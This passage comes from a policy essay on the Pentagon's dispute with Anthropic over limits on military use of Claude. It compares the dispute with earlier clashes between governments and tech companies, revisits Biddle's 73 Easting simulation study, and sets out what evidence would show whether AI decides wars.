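The personality-based account also fits the evidence reasonably well. Hegseth's department kept fighting Anthropic while other officials worked with the company. In May, a month after Amodei's constructive meeting at the White House, a New York Times reporter asked Michael whether Anthropic could do anything to get back into favour, and he answered "not at the Department of War". If the whole government had considered the company a rival power or an ideological enemy, we would expect the White House and the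 NSA to have kept their distance too.

### Why not just end the contract?

Ball accepts that the government has the right to choose its suppliers. In *Clawed*, an essay that Smith quotes at length, he says the Trump administration "has a point", because Anthropic's limits looked more like military policy than technical advice. He thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to such terms. He thought the rational response was to cancel the contract and explain why in public. Instead the government threatened to cut Anthropic off from every company that worked with the military, which could have included the cloud providers that run its models. Ball took this as a warning to all American businesses that the government would end them if they didn't accept its terms.

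He also doubts that "all lawful use" is a normal Pentagon demand. A missile contract has no clause saying that the buyer may use the missile for every lawful purpose. The phrase leaves open who decides what is lawful, and in practice the administration would decide until a court stopped it.

Ball's argument is a strong one against the dependence explanation. Cancelling the contract and signing up other suppliers would have solved that problem. Trying to ruin Anthropic wouldn't have made the Pentagon less dependent on Claude, and it could have lost the country one of its best AI companies.

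Thompson has an easier answer, because he argues that a state would want to destroy a company that insisted on its independence. But he didn't want the government to destroy Anthropic, and he called the penalty an extreme measure that had met "near universal dismay". The government didn't act as if survival was at stake. It gave itself six months to stop using Claude, kept negotiating for days after the ban, and later admitted in court that Hegseth had no legal basis for the broadest part of his order.

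The Pentagon may have had a more calculating motive. If it expected many such disputes with AI companies, one harsh punishment might persuade the others to give in. Suppose it deals with ten suppliers, each with a 50 per cent chance of demanding limits. If ruining one company cuts that chance to 10 per cent for the other nine, the Pentagon avoids between three and four disputes on average. That would be a structural reason for an excessive penalty, and it fits Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic.

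The OpenAI deal counts against this, however, because a government that wanted to teach suppliers never to ask for limits wouldn't have agreed to written limits with another supplier hours later. Wiblin adds that OpenAI got the same conditions for ending its contract that had supposedly been intolerable from Anthropic. The structural account therefore explains the severity of the punishment less well than it explains any other part of the case, and anger or partisan dislike explains it much more easily.

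Some of the government's supporters distinguish its demand from its punishment of Anthropic. AFPI, a pro-Trump think tank, filed the only outside brief in Washington supporting the government. It argues that a company can't embed itself in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. But it accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, and it agrees with Lin that national security doesn't put officials beyond the reach of the courts. On that view, it could be reasonable both for the Pentagon to insist on its terms and for Anthropic to walk away.

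The AFPI view resembles an argument by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, that elected leaders, not executives, should regulate the military. Any elected government might insist on this, whatever it thought of AI's power. Wiblin replies that democracies also let people refuse work they object to. He cites a poll in which nearly twice as many Americans supported AI companies' limits on military use as said the military should use the companies' tools however it wants. The poll suggests that a government could have accepted the limits without losing many votes, though it doesn't show who should decide.

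### Five other disputes

One case can't show what would have happened with other people in charge, so it helps to look at other companies that have controlled something a government wanted.

| Dispute | Main leaders | Could the government go elsewhere? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Project Maven, 2018 | Sundar Pichai; Jim Mattis, under Trump | Yes | Google left, with no penalty |
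| Apple and the FBI, 2016 | Tim Cook; James Comey, under Obama | Not at first | A court battle, which ended when the FBI found another way in |
| Starlink in Ukraine, from 2022 | Elon Musk; Lloyd Austin, under Biden | No | The Pentagon became a customer |
| Microsoft and Israel's Unit 8200, 2025 | Satya Nadella and Brad Smith; Israeli military leaders | Probably | Microsoft cut off some services, with no public penalty |
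| China's technology companies, from 2020 | Jack Ma and others; Xi Jinping | Had little need to | Fines, a cancelled share sale and obedience |

Google is the closest comparison, because it worked on Project Maven, an early version of the system that later included Claude, and Trump was president both times. In April 2018, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project. In June, Google told its staff that it wouldn't renew the contract, and Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google's refusal was far broader than Anthropic's, but the Pentagon under Mattis didn't try to ruin the company. Google later won a share of a large military cloud contract, and in 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

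A different defence secretary may explain the milder response, but the incentives were different too. Maven was a small project then, other companies could do the work, and nobody thought that software for finding vehicles in videos would make Google a rival to the state. Google was also giving in to its own staff, while Anthropic's leaders took their case to the public. Trump did attack Google in March 2019 for supposedly helping the Chinese military, but he met Pichai later that month and declared himself satisfied. Personal contact seems to have settled that quarrel.

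Apple's dispute with the FBI shows that a serious conflict can happen without Trump or Hegseth. After a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI wanted to get into one attacker's iPhone. A court ordered Apple to write software that would disable some of the phone's protections. Cook refused in a public letter, arguing that the software would endanger every iPhone user. Obama and Comey were much more restrained than Trump and Hegseth, but the conflict still happened because only Apple could easily do what the FBI wanted.

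It ended as the dependence explanation would predict. In late March 2016, the FBI said that an outside party had helped it to open the phone, and it dropped the case. But people mattered here as well. The Justice Department's inspector general later reported that a senior FBI official had suspected one of the bureau's unit chiefs of wanting a court ruling against Apple more than a technical solution. And Obama's government kept the argument in court, without threatening Apple's other business. (Trump, then a candidate, called for a boycott of Apple.)

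Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gave Musk much more control over a war than Anthropic has ever had, because SpaceX could decide where Ukrainian forces had a connection. Anthropic could not switch off a model once it was installed. In September 2022, Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. He said agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

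If Thompson's argument is right, the American government should have found this intolerable. Instead, the Pentagon signed a contract with SpaceX in 2023 to pay for Starlink in Ukraine. One reason is that Musk was limiting Ukraine's operations, not America's, and the Biden administration was also nervous about attacks on Crimea. Another is that nobody else could offer a comparable service.

In June 2025, Musk quarrelled with Trump as bitterly as Amodei ever quarrelled with Hegseth, and Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found that most were vital to the Pentagon and NASA, so the government kept them. Personal hostility isn't enough to bring severe punishment when the government can't manage without the company.

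**Microsoft** acted on almost the same objection to surveillance as Anthropic. In August 2025, the Guardian and two Israeli outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's main electronic spying unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of phone calls by Palestinians on Microsoft's cloud. The following month, Microsoft cut off some of the Israeli military's cloud and AI services, saying it didn't provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. It was enforcing its existing terms, after protests by its employees.

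Israel didn't publicly punish the company. It had less reason to start a fight because it had little power over a much larger American business whose other services it still wanted. The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 planned to move its data to Amazon. Amodei, by contrast, faced his own government, which could threaten his customers, his cloud providers and his right to sell his products.

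**China** comes closest to the behaviour that Thompson and Smith expect from every state. In October 2020, Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised Chinese regulators in a speech. Ten days later, they halted the share sale of Ant Group, his financial technology company, which would have raised more than $34 billion. The next year, they fined Alibaba about $2.8 billion. The government then went after other businesses, including the ride-hailing service Didi and private tutoring companies. This campaign against a whole class of powerful businesses is the pattern that Wiblin looked for and didn't find in Washington.

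Even in China, people affected when the government acted and how severely. Ma's speech seems to have triggered the action against Ant, and Xi reportedly made the decision himself. By February 2025, Xi's priorities had changed. He wanted private companies to help with economic growth and competition with the United States, and he invited Ma to a public meeting with business leaders.

Chinese AI companies don't have open disputes with the military like Anthropic's. The structural pressure may still exist, because companies that can't refuse wouldn't have such disputes. Chinese law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Ball thinks this obedience hurts Chinese technology companies abroad, since foreign customers regard them as assets of the military and hesitate to rely on them. When he worked in government, he reassured foreign officials that they were dealing with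 Microsoft and not with the US government. Punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's terms makes that reassurance harder to give.

### Important enough to fight over, replaceable enough to punish

The situation and the people together explain the comparison cases better than either does alone. The situation makes conflict likely, because a government will often want something from a company that controls a useful technology and has its own views about how to use it. The people in charge affect when the conflict starts and how much damage it does.

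Some invented numbers show how the two causes work together. Suppose a serious disagreement over terms is 20 per cent likely with an ordinary supplier and 80 per cent likely with the only supplier of a vital AI model. Suppose also that cautious leaders try to ruin the company in 10 per cent of such disagreements, and combative leaders in 50 per cent.

| | Cautious leaders | Combative leaders |
|---|---|---|
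| Ordinary supplier | 2% | 10% |
| Only supplier of a vital AI model | 8% | 40% |

Replacing the combative leaders with cautious ones would cut the risk from 40 per cent to 8. Finding enough other suppliers to make the company one among many would cut it to 10. Hegseth and the Pentagon's dependence on Claude could therefore both be to blame. But even with cautious leaders, there would still be an 80 per cent chance of a serious disagreement, roughly like the one with Apple.

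Dependence can also protect a company, which the table doesn't show. The government needed SpaceX too much to punish it, while Google's part in Maven was too minor to be worth a fight. Anthropic was in between, because Claude was good enough that losing it alarmed the Pentagon, but insiders told Axios that rivals could come close within months. Hegseth could therefore threaten the company and expect to replace it before the damage became serious. Mythos then made Anthropic harder to replace, and the government became more willing to work with it, even though Hegseth and Michael were still in their jobs.

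Leaders are also partly shaped by their situation. Anthropic told the court that giving up its two limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Its staff had joined a company that promised to be careful with AI, so a chief executive who signed whatever the Pentagon wanted might have lost many of them. Google's retreat from Maven shows how much pressure employees can apply. Another chief executive in Amodei's place might have refused more quietly or compromised sooner, but would not necessarily have accepted the Pentagon's terms.

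Hegseth had more freedom. His president and his own strategy memo committed him to "any lawful use", but neither required him to threaten Anthropic's business with other companies. Rinehart similarly thinks it was reasonable for the state to insist on deciding how the military lawfully uses AI, but not to retaliate against a company that turned down the new deal. Many defence secretaries would probably have made the same demand, and most could have accepted Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

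## What evidence would separate the rival views?

Nobody can rerun the 2026 war with Iran without AI, or the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic under a different defence secretary. But researchers have simulated a battle from the 1991 Gulf War, changing the equipment and the soldiers' skill separately. Aschenbrenner cites that war as proof that a technological lead can be decisive. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, used the simulation results to argue that the Coalition's technology let it win with so few losses only because the Iraqis made mistakes that the technology could exploit.

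### The battle of 73 Easting

Biddle wanted to explain why so few Coalition troops died in the 1991 Gulf War. The Coalition sent 795,000 troops and lost 240, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Some analysts credited technology and others credited better soldiers. As the Dupuy Institute points out, both groups thought the war had proved them right, so the victory alone couldn't settle the argument.

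On 26 February 1991, an American armoured cavalry regiment ran into a brigade of Iraq's Republican Guard in a sandstorm, near a map line called 73 Easting. The Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire. The Iraqis fought back, but they had made two basic mistakes. They had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in, which showed the Americans where to aim and didn't stop shells. Their lookouts also gave no warning, so many crews were probably outside their tanks when the attack began.

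Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, describe how researchers rebuilt the battle. They had the position of each American vehicle to within a metre over six hours, and soldiers who had fought there watched a reconstruction and helped to correct it. The researchers then loaded the data into Janus, an Army combat simulation. Biddle compared a base case, which resembled the real battle, with seven variations:

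| Run | American advantages | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Both | 2 |
| A | Thermal sights and air supremacy | None | Almost 50 |
| B | Thermal sights and air supremacy | No warning | 5 |
| C | Thermal sights and air supremacy | Poor positions | About 2 |
| D | Air supremacy only | Poor positions | 39 |
| E | Air supremacy only | Both | 16 |
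| F | Neither | Both | 40 |
| G | Thermal sights and air supremacy, but a straggling attack | Both | More than 25 |

In run A, the Americans kept all their technology and still lost more than 70 per cent of their vehicles. Thermal sights let them see through the sandstorm, but a tank below ground level stays hidden until its own crew spots a target. The two sides therefore met at short range, where the sights helped much less.

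The runs also show that the sights had no single value. Without them, the Americans lost 14 more vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes (base case to E), but about 37 more when the Iraqis had warning (C to D). Biddle concluded that new technology acts as a "wedge", widening the gap between skilled and unskilled armies while changing much less between two skilled ones.

### What the critics said

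Biddle answered his critics in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press had argued that either better equipment or better training would have been enough on its own. He cited Burqan, where US Marines with older weapons repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. Biddle replied that most Coalition troops had to attack prepared positions, which is much harder than defending. In *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, Press credited American and British ground troops' overwhelming superiority in both training and equipment.

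Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press asked why the Coalition won so easily, while Biddle asked why its losses were unprecedentedly low. The difference matters for AI because a technology could save thousands of lives without changing who wins.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle had built his case on one short battle. Biddle answered that the simulation took up about eight of his article's 40 pages and was only one of several tests. At the Army's National Training Center, for example, highly trained soldiers playing the enemy with simulated Soviet tanks regularly beat American units that had the latest equipment. His reply is good, but the exact numbers still depend on the simulation, Janus. Christenson and Zirkle's base case closely matched the real losses but not the shooting. Their simulated Americans fired 477 tank rounds, compared with 125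 in the real battle. The researchers lacked data on the deadlier ammunition that the real tanks used, and they averaged only three runs.

### An equivalent study of AI

A similar study of AI would begin with a detailed record of a real battle, including what the software recommended, what the officers saw and what they did next. The armed forces don't always keep such records. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) quotes a Navy technology official who said the service was capturing "miniscule percentages" of the data its warships produced.

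Researchers would then refight the battle with AI on both sides, on one side and on neither, and repeat each version with skilled and unskilled troops. They would also have to let both sides change their plans. Biddle kept the vehicles' historical routes in almost every run, which was reasonable for testing a different gunsight. But an army that knew its enemy had an AI targeting system would hide, move and attack differently, so fixed routes would leave out much of AI's effect.

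Evidence about skill needs careful interpretation because AI might supply some of that skill. Software could have alerted the Iraqis that their tanks were visible or that a lookout had stopped reporting. If AI helps unskilled armies avoid such basic mistakes, they might gain more from it than skilled armies do, which could narrow the gap that Biddle argues technology widened.

The armed forces could also test AI in exercises by giving it to randomly chosen units and withholding it from the rest. Suppose a unit normally wins half its exercises. If AI raises that to 60 per cent, researchers would need about 400 exercises with AI and 400 without to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference. If AI raises it to 95 per cent, about 15 of each would be enough. A decisive advantage in single engagements should therefore be easy to detect. If dozens of these exercises showed no clear advantage,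 AI probably wouldn't be decisive at that level.

Pentagon policy makes such a trial harder to run. Under the Department of War's January memo, exercises without meaningful use of AI will face a funding review, so commanders have a reason not to include a comparison group that works without it. The memo also ties future funding for AI projects to measures of use and "mission impact", which gives project managers a reason to choose measures that make their projects look good.

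### Is AI decisive or only important?

These observations would help to separate the two views:

| What to look for | If AI is decisive | If AI is important but not decisive |
|---|---|---|
| Two forces matched in everything but AI | The side with better AI wins almost every time | It wins somewhat more often, or wins at lower cost |
| Countermeasures | They come too late to change the result | They restore parity while the loser can still recover |
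| A lead in models | It becomes weapons in service before rivals catch up | Rivals catch up first, or field their own weapons at about the same time |
| A weaker state with better AI | It beats a stronger state | It holds out longer but doesn't win |

The second row depends on how long the war lasts. A three-month advantage could decide a campaign as short as the fall of France in 1940, but it might hardly matter in a four-year war. Governments can also change how quickly countermeasures arrive. Steckler reports that Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system and can now do it in as little as two weeks.

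For the third row, outsiders could partly check whether the Pentagon meets the memo's target of making the latest models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. By comparison, Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available on its top-secret government cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). China is about seven months behind on average, so with an 18-month delay it would have an equally good model 11 months before American forces could use theirs on that network. With a 30-day delay, American forces would have about six months' head start, plus however long China took to put its own model into service.

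Making a model available doesn't mean anyone will use it in battle. A defence official told Steckler that during the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship put off installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Machines take even longer to enter service. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012 and flew it a year later, but didn't clear it for operations until 2019.

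Slow adoption in peacetime is only moderate evidence that AI won't be decisive. Steckler expects a total war against an equal opponent to remove most obstacles to adoption, though not the shortage of factories or the difficulty of fitting new systems into an army. Even Ukraine, which was fighting for survival, didn't receive its first F-16s until August 2024, 15 months after the United States agreed to their transfer, and needed several more months to use them well.

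A weaker state's victory would be strong evidence that AI is decisive, but only if AI clearly helped it win the fighting, since weaker states have often won without AI by outlasting an enemy who cared less. War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, describes uncrewed systems as evolutionary because they haven't made conventional armed forces obsolete. That test is too strict, because precision bombs tipped the 2001 campaign in Afghanistan without making conventional forces obsolete.

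None of these tests would show that AI will decide the contest between the United States and China over several decades. That would also require evidence that one country's lead in AI keeps growing and makes it richer or better armed, even after the other has access to similar models.

### Do disputes survive a change of leaders?

The structural and personality-based accounts of disputes between AI firms and governments also make different predictions:

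| What to look for | Structural account | Personality-based account |
|---|---|---|
| New officials or executives | Conflict continues or soon returns | Conflict fades |
| Firms that accepted the government's terms | Some clash with it later | They stay on good terms unless they offend someone |
| Other governments | Similar conflicts under very different leaders | Conflicts mainly under combative leaders |
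| More capable models | Disputes become more frequent and serious | No consistent pattern |

Some evidence on the second row should arrive soon. The January memo's deadline for putting "any lawful use" terms into all the Pentagon's AI contracts passed in July 2026. Defense One (2026) explains that under these terms, AI only has to meet the legal standard that applies to the use of force in general. Firms that signed without complaint could still object when the military asks for something their staff find intolerable. If several objected, Anthropic would look less unusual.

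The subject of their fights would matter too. The memo also bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" and orders benchmarks for model objectivity. A fight over whether a model is too left-wing would suggest party politics, while a fight over whether a company can refuse a military operation would better fit the structural account.

The Republicans lost the November 2026 midterm elections, so Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. The change will test the partisan explanation better than the personal one, because Trump will still be president and choose who runs the Pentagon. Party would seem less important if Democratic leaders also insisted that the government must have the final say over military AI, and more important if they defended Anthropic and went after companies close to Trump. Congress could also pass rules on military use that apply to every AI company.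 If the conflict then ended with the same officials in charge, the lack of clear rules was probably a large part of the problem. If it continued, we would learn very little, because those officials would still be running it.

The next president, who takes office in January 2029, will probably replace most of the officials at once. Models should be much more capable by then, so disputes might get worse even under a calmer government, which would be strong evidence for the structural account. If the disputes disappeared despite the better models, the personality-based account would be much stronger. A cleaner test of Hegseth's or Amodei's part in the dispute would be to replace only that person, with the same president still in office.

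A change of leadership is a less controlled test than Biddle's simulations, in which he could correct one mistake and keep everything else the same. Trump might replace a defence secretary because he had already decided to reconcile with the AI companies. A court ruling might also stop a new secretary from doing what Hegseth did, and we could then wrongly attribute the new secretary's restraint to a milder temperament.

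### How far one observation should move us

Suppose Hegseth leaves, and the chance of another serious dispute between the Pentagon and an AI company within two years is 60 per cent if the structural account is right and 20 per cent if the personality-based account is. A dispute is then three times as likely under the structural account, so someone who started with even odds should raise their confidence in that account to 75 per cent if one occurs. If two years pass without a dispute, they should lower it to 33 per cent.

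| Initial confidence in the structural account | After a new dispute | After two years without one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 80% | 92% | 67% |

The calculation treats the two accounts as rivals, but both can be partly true, so the result is best read as confidence that the situation matters more than the people. A second observation that was also three times as likely under the situational account would raise that confidence from 75 per cent to 90, but only if it were independent of the first. Two newspaper stories from the same anonymous official should count as one observation.

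The same arithmetic applies to AI in war, but even odds may be too high a starting point. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* cites the analyst Andrew Krepinevich's count of only ten revolutions in military affairs since the fourteenth century. It also lists six inventions that people wrongly hailed as revolutions, including dynamite, the torpedo and the atom bomb. Someone who began at 10 per cent would reach only 25 per cent after the same observation. But none of those inventions could do research or help to design its own successor, so AI's record over the past year is a good reason to start higher than history alone suggests.

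### Evidence that misleads

**Claims from officials and companies** often reveal more about the speaker's interests than about AI. Suppose a company would certainly praise its targeting software if it worked and would have a 90 per cent chance of praising it if it didn't. Someone who gave the software a 50 per cent chance of working should raise that only to 53 per cent after hearing the praise. A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight. In January 2026, for example, the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for drones, said the state of drone swarming was "overstated", according to Steckler.

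Armies at war have similar incentives. The US Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports Russia's claim that its Lancet attack drones hit 77.7 per cent of the time. The figure's precision doesn't make it reliable, because Russia did the counting.

Steckler cites an American intelligence official's figure that analysts could process 5,000 targets a day with Claude's help, but American forces struck only about 340 a day in Iran. Once analysts can process nearly 15 times as many targets as pilots and missile crews can hit, further increases, even if measured accurately, are weak evidence of who will win.

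**Secrecy** hides both successes and failures. A state that has broken into its rival's networks will keep quiet, and so will an army whose software targeted the wrong building. We can't assume that these omissions cancel out. Independent testers with access to classified results could help, but Steckler reports that a May 2025 memo cut the staff of the Pentagon's testing office by nearly 74 per cent and its budget by 80 per cent. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth lists testing among the "barriers" his department is "blowing up". Cutting back testing may get useful tools to soldiers sooner, but it will also leave fewer people able to judge whether the tools work.

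One-sided wars make it hard to tell what caused the victory, because the winner is usually better at almost everything. Observers can also draw lasting but wrong lessons from them. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* describes how the air campaigns in Bosnia and Kosovo strengthened the belief that the United States could achieve its goals largely from the air, although substantial local forces were fighting on the ground in both.

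**Leaders' actions** show what they believe about AI, but those beliefs may be wrong. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) notes that a Chinese military encyclopedia drew lessons from the 1991 war about electronic warfare, air attack and logistics, but left out the Coalition's superior skill. A government that spends heavily on military AI could be making the same error, and its rival may copy the spending out of fear. An arms race is therefore poor evidence that AI decides wars. It is much better evidence about officials' disputes with AI companies, because those disputes depend on what officials believe.
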